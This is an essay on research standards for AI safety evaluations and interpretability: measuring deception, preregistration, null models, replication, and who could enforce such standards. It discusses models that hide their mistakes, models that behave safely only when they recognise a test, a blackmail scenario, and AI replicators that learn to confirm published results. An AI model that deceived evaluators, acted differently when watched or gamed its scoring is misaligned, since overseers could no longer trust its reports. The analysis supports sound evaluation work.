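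### Does the test measure deception?

In the deleted-file example, an agent that reports the file as safe may be hiding its mistake, but it may also have lost track of what it did or filled in a standard progress report without checking. All three would produce the same false statement, so even a perfect count of such statements would not measure deception.

The team could also separate some of these cases by showing the same log to a second copy of the model and asking directly whether the file still exists. If the copy usually answers yes, the original agent was probably confused. If it usually answers no, deception becomes more likely, though the agent could still have been careless.

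A harder problem arises when the model recognises that it is being tested. Navaie warns that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so passing it may not be reassuring. Suppose a model hides its mistakes in 10% of real tasks, but never in the 80% of tests that it recognises. The evaluation will find a rate of 2%. With 10,000 replies, the 95% interval would run from about 1.7% to 2.3%, far below the true rate of 10%. Preregistering the study would not correct this error.

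Recognition could also raise the measured rate. A model that treats the blackmail scenario as fiction might write the threat because it seems to fit the plot. A team therefore cannot assume that the true rate is higher than the measured one.

Researchers can make scenarios more realistic, compare versions that differ only in how artificial they look, and keep some scenarios private. Open reporting lets everyone inspect the scenarios, but it can also make the tests less valid, because published scenarios can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise them.

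Even a perfectly realistic test would leave some uncertainty. Navaie points out that the possible inputs to a capable model are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can show that a failure will never happen.

Critics of preregistration in psychology also argue that it does not fix vague theories. If a theory is only that stress "affects" memory, almost any result would fit it, whether stress improves memory or impairs it. Researchers could preregister an experiment on it, follow the plan exactly and still learn very little. The claim that models have "deceptive tendencies" is just as vague, because it is compatible with a rate of 2% or 30%, in one scenario or in all of them. A team that preregisters a test of this claim has to choose a number, but does not need a good reason for choosing it.

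### What is easier than in medicine

AI researchers have some advantages that medical researchers lack. A researcher who has a model's weights can run the same input as often as necessary, change any activation and then restore the original. A doctor cannot undo a treatment and give the same patient a placebo instead, or create a second patient who is identical except for one missing mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that interpretability researchers can examine the whole system, intervene on any part of it and build null models whenever they need them, often with few resources.

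Full access also helps with non-identifiability. If two explanations predict different results for some intervention, the researcher can usually carry it out, whereas in medicine it might be impossible or unethical.

The advantages are smaller for outsiders studying the leading commercial models. Without the weights, they can send prompts and read replies but cannot patch activations or make a copy with randomised weights. Most people with full access work for the companies whose models need checking.

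### Is usefulness a better test?

Some researchers would judge interpretability by its practical results. If a method lets engineers detect false statements or stop a model from blackmailing people, it may not matter whether its explanation of the mechanism is unique. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Nanda and colleagues think interpretability can be wholly pragmatic. Méloux and colleagues also take this view seriously, and think that stating such goals openly resolves the dispute over patching "illusions".

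This is a good answer to non-identifiability in some cases. An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour can use any of several circuits, provided the intervention works. But the claim that it works is also empirical, and can be wrong for familiar reasons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which shares the pragmatic outlook, points out that a benchmark of usefulness can produce false findings if it has no null model or measure of uncertainty.

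Steering experiments show why a method needs to be compared with simple alternatives. In an invented example, a team finds a "blackmail direction" in a model's activations, and pushing the activations away from it reduces blackmail from 30% of runs to 10%. Pushing them equally far in random directions reduces it to 12% on average, because almost any disturbance of that size makes the model less able to carry out a plan. A one-line instruction not to threaten anyone reduces it to 8%. Without these two comparisons, nobody could tell that the direction added almost nothing.

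To judge whether a method works, Lan and colleagues want researchers to check benchmark results against what happens after deployment. A method may steer a model well on one benchmark but fail in use because the benchmark left out difficult cases. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* makes a similar argument about any measure that stands in for the real goal. Success on that measure supports a broader claim only if researchers have ruled out explanations for the success under which the method would still fail at the goal itself.

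Usefulness is therefore a reasonable aim, and it can replace the search for a unique mechanism when the application is narrow and the team can measure success directly. It works least well for the rare, severe failures that most concern safety researchers, because nobody can wait for many of them to happen and count how often the method helped.

### Who could enforce the standards?

| Enforcer | What it could do | Main weakness |
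|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals | Make plans, full reporting and controls a condition of acceptance | Cannot reach results that companies publish themselves |
| Funders | Require plans before paying, and pay for replications | Cannot reach research that companies fund |
| AI companies | Set internal rules and give outsiders access | Have an interest in the result and lose time to competitors |
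| Regulators and public buyers | Demand evidence before a product is sold or used | Need technical staff, and their rules may lag behind the methods |
| Independent replicators | Repeat studies and publish what they find | Have no power to compel, and often lack access and money |

Navaie regards adoption as a coordination problem. A company that submits its safety claims to hostile replication pays for the work and may release its model later, which gives an advantage to competitors that skip replication. Each company might accept the requirement if all of them had to follow it, but none wants to go first. Navaie suggests three ways around this disadvantage.

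Conferences and journals could enforce these standards by rejecting papers that make important safety claims without a replication package, an adversarial test and an account of the uncertainties. Everyone who wanted to publish would then have to do the same extra work. Navaie cites CONSORT, medicine's guideline for reporting randomised trials, as a precedent, but journals that endorsed it often did not check whether authors had followed it.

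Navaie proposes that organisers audit a random sample of accepted papers and choose some important claims by lottery for independent verification. If a conference audited 5% of its papers, an author who misreported one study would have a 5% chance of an audit, and one who did so in ten papers would have a 40% chance of at least one. A conference with 5,000 papers would need 250 audits, which would take about 360 hours at 87 minutes each, the time the expert at *BMJ Open* needed to check eight items. A large conference could manage that, but the estimate covers only comparing each paper with the checklist, and rerunning the experiments would take far more work.

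Funders could pay for some of the reruns. Navaie suggests funders set aside 5–10% of their AI safety budgets for teams with a credible plan to refute a prominent claim. This spreads the cost and gives researchers a reason to do work that rarely advances a career. The funding would have little effect on studies inside companies unless the companies also gave the replicators access.

Regulators and government buyers are the only outside bodies on the list that could impose requirements on those companies. Navaie proposes writing standards for research evidence into the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act, international technical standards and purchasing rules. Navaie judges that an organisation could comply fully with the EU code for general-purpose models and the main American and international risk-management standards, yet still do badly on the proposed research code. Neither of the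 two risk-management standards requires researchers to preregister an analysis plan, for example. Experience with clinical trials suggests that a legal duty would help but would need active enforcement, since some trial results still go unreported despite the threat of fines.

### Confidentiality

A company could cite trade secrets or the risk of misuse to hide a weak result, so Navaie would have a committee decide what a team may withhold. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. (A company's own safety team could replace the outside expert when the necessary knowledge is secret, but important safety claims would still need a named external reviewer.)

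For each restriction, the committee would record who might misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether removing details would be enough, what level of access to allow and when to reconsider. A public log would name the committee's members and the type of material withheld. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members would be new.

This would make secrecy easier to challenge, but it is a lot of work for one prompt. The lead researcher also has a stake in the decision. A lighter version could involve the committee only when a company uses a claim to justify releasing a model, and require only the public log entry from other teams.

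### Reviewing that continues after publication

Independent replicators need somewhere to put their results. A failed replication of a single experiment may be too small to publish, so it ends up in a forum comment or private message. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for such material, including negative results, partial results, criticisms and reruns.

Each experiment would have a page with its hypotheses, evidence, code and claims. Other researchers could comment on it or continue the work at any time, and the platform would record who contributed what. Reviewers could build a public portfolio, as programmers do on GitHub, or remain anonymous. The aim is to give people some credit for checking research, which currently brings little prestige.

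People would also use the platform to develop guidelines. Someone might propose requiring a certain test in every circuit study, citing a case where the test exposed an error. Others could reply with evidence that the test is unreliable. Professional auditors could read the whole argument before deciding whether to require the test, and revisit the argument if the evidence changed.

The most ambitious part would trace which claims depend on others. If several papers relied on a patching method and a later study found that the method could activate hidden pathways, the system would lower its rating of those papers' claims and alert anyone following them. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace these connections, with people checking for mistakes. The connections would be useful even without the ratings. A numerical rating would depend on someone's judgement of how strongly each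 claim relies on the others, and readers might mistake it for a measured probability.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no users yet, and it would be of little use without users. They hope to attract people from the forums where interpretability researchers already criticise one another's work. It could also fail as voluntary registers do, by attracting careful researchers and missing everyone else. Unlike a register, it would not need the original authors' cooperation, because anyone could open a page about a published claim.

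### Existing replication efforts

Second Look Research has already begun systematically producing open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies, and it ran a fellowship for this purpose in summer 2026. It is a small organisation. According to *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, it was still looking for a full-time cofounder when it was recruiting for the fellowship.

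Second Look also plans to rerun selected experiments whenever a major new model appears, starting with one part-time student. It expects each rerun to cost between nothing and $5,000, far less than repeating a clinical trial. But computing is only part of the work. The fellows found that published code was sometimes incomplete or used different settings from the paper, and that writing up a replication could take longer than the programming.

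Rerunning the original code repeats any mistakes in it. A team that writes its own code from the paper's description is more likely to find them, but this takes longer, and any difference in results could come from either version. Rerunning a test of deception on a newer model adds another problem, because the model may have seen the original paper in training.

AI systems may soon do much of this work. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) describe Replica, a large collection of replication tasks for training such systems, with automatically generated rubrics for scoring their attempts. They note that replicating a paper usually reveals details the original left unspecified, which a reviewer would want to know about. If a system scores higher for matching the published result than for running the experiment correctly, it will learn to confirm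 papers, including wrong ones. Researchers could test for this by giving it some papers whose results are known to be false and counting how many it reports as replicated.
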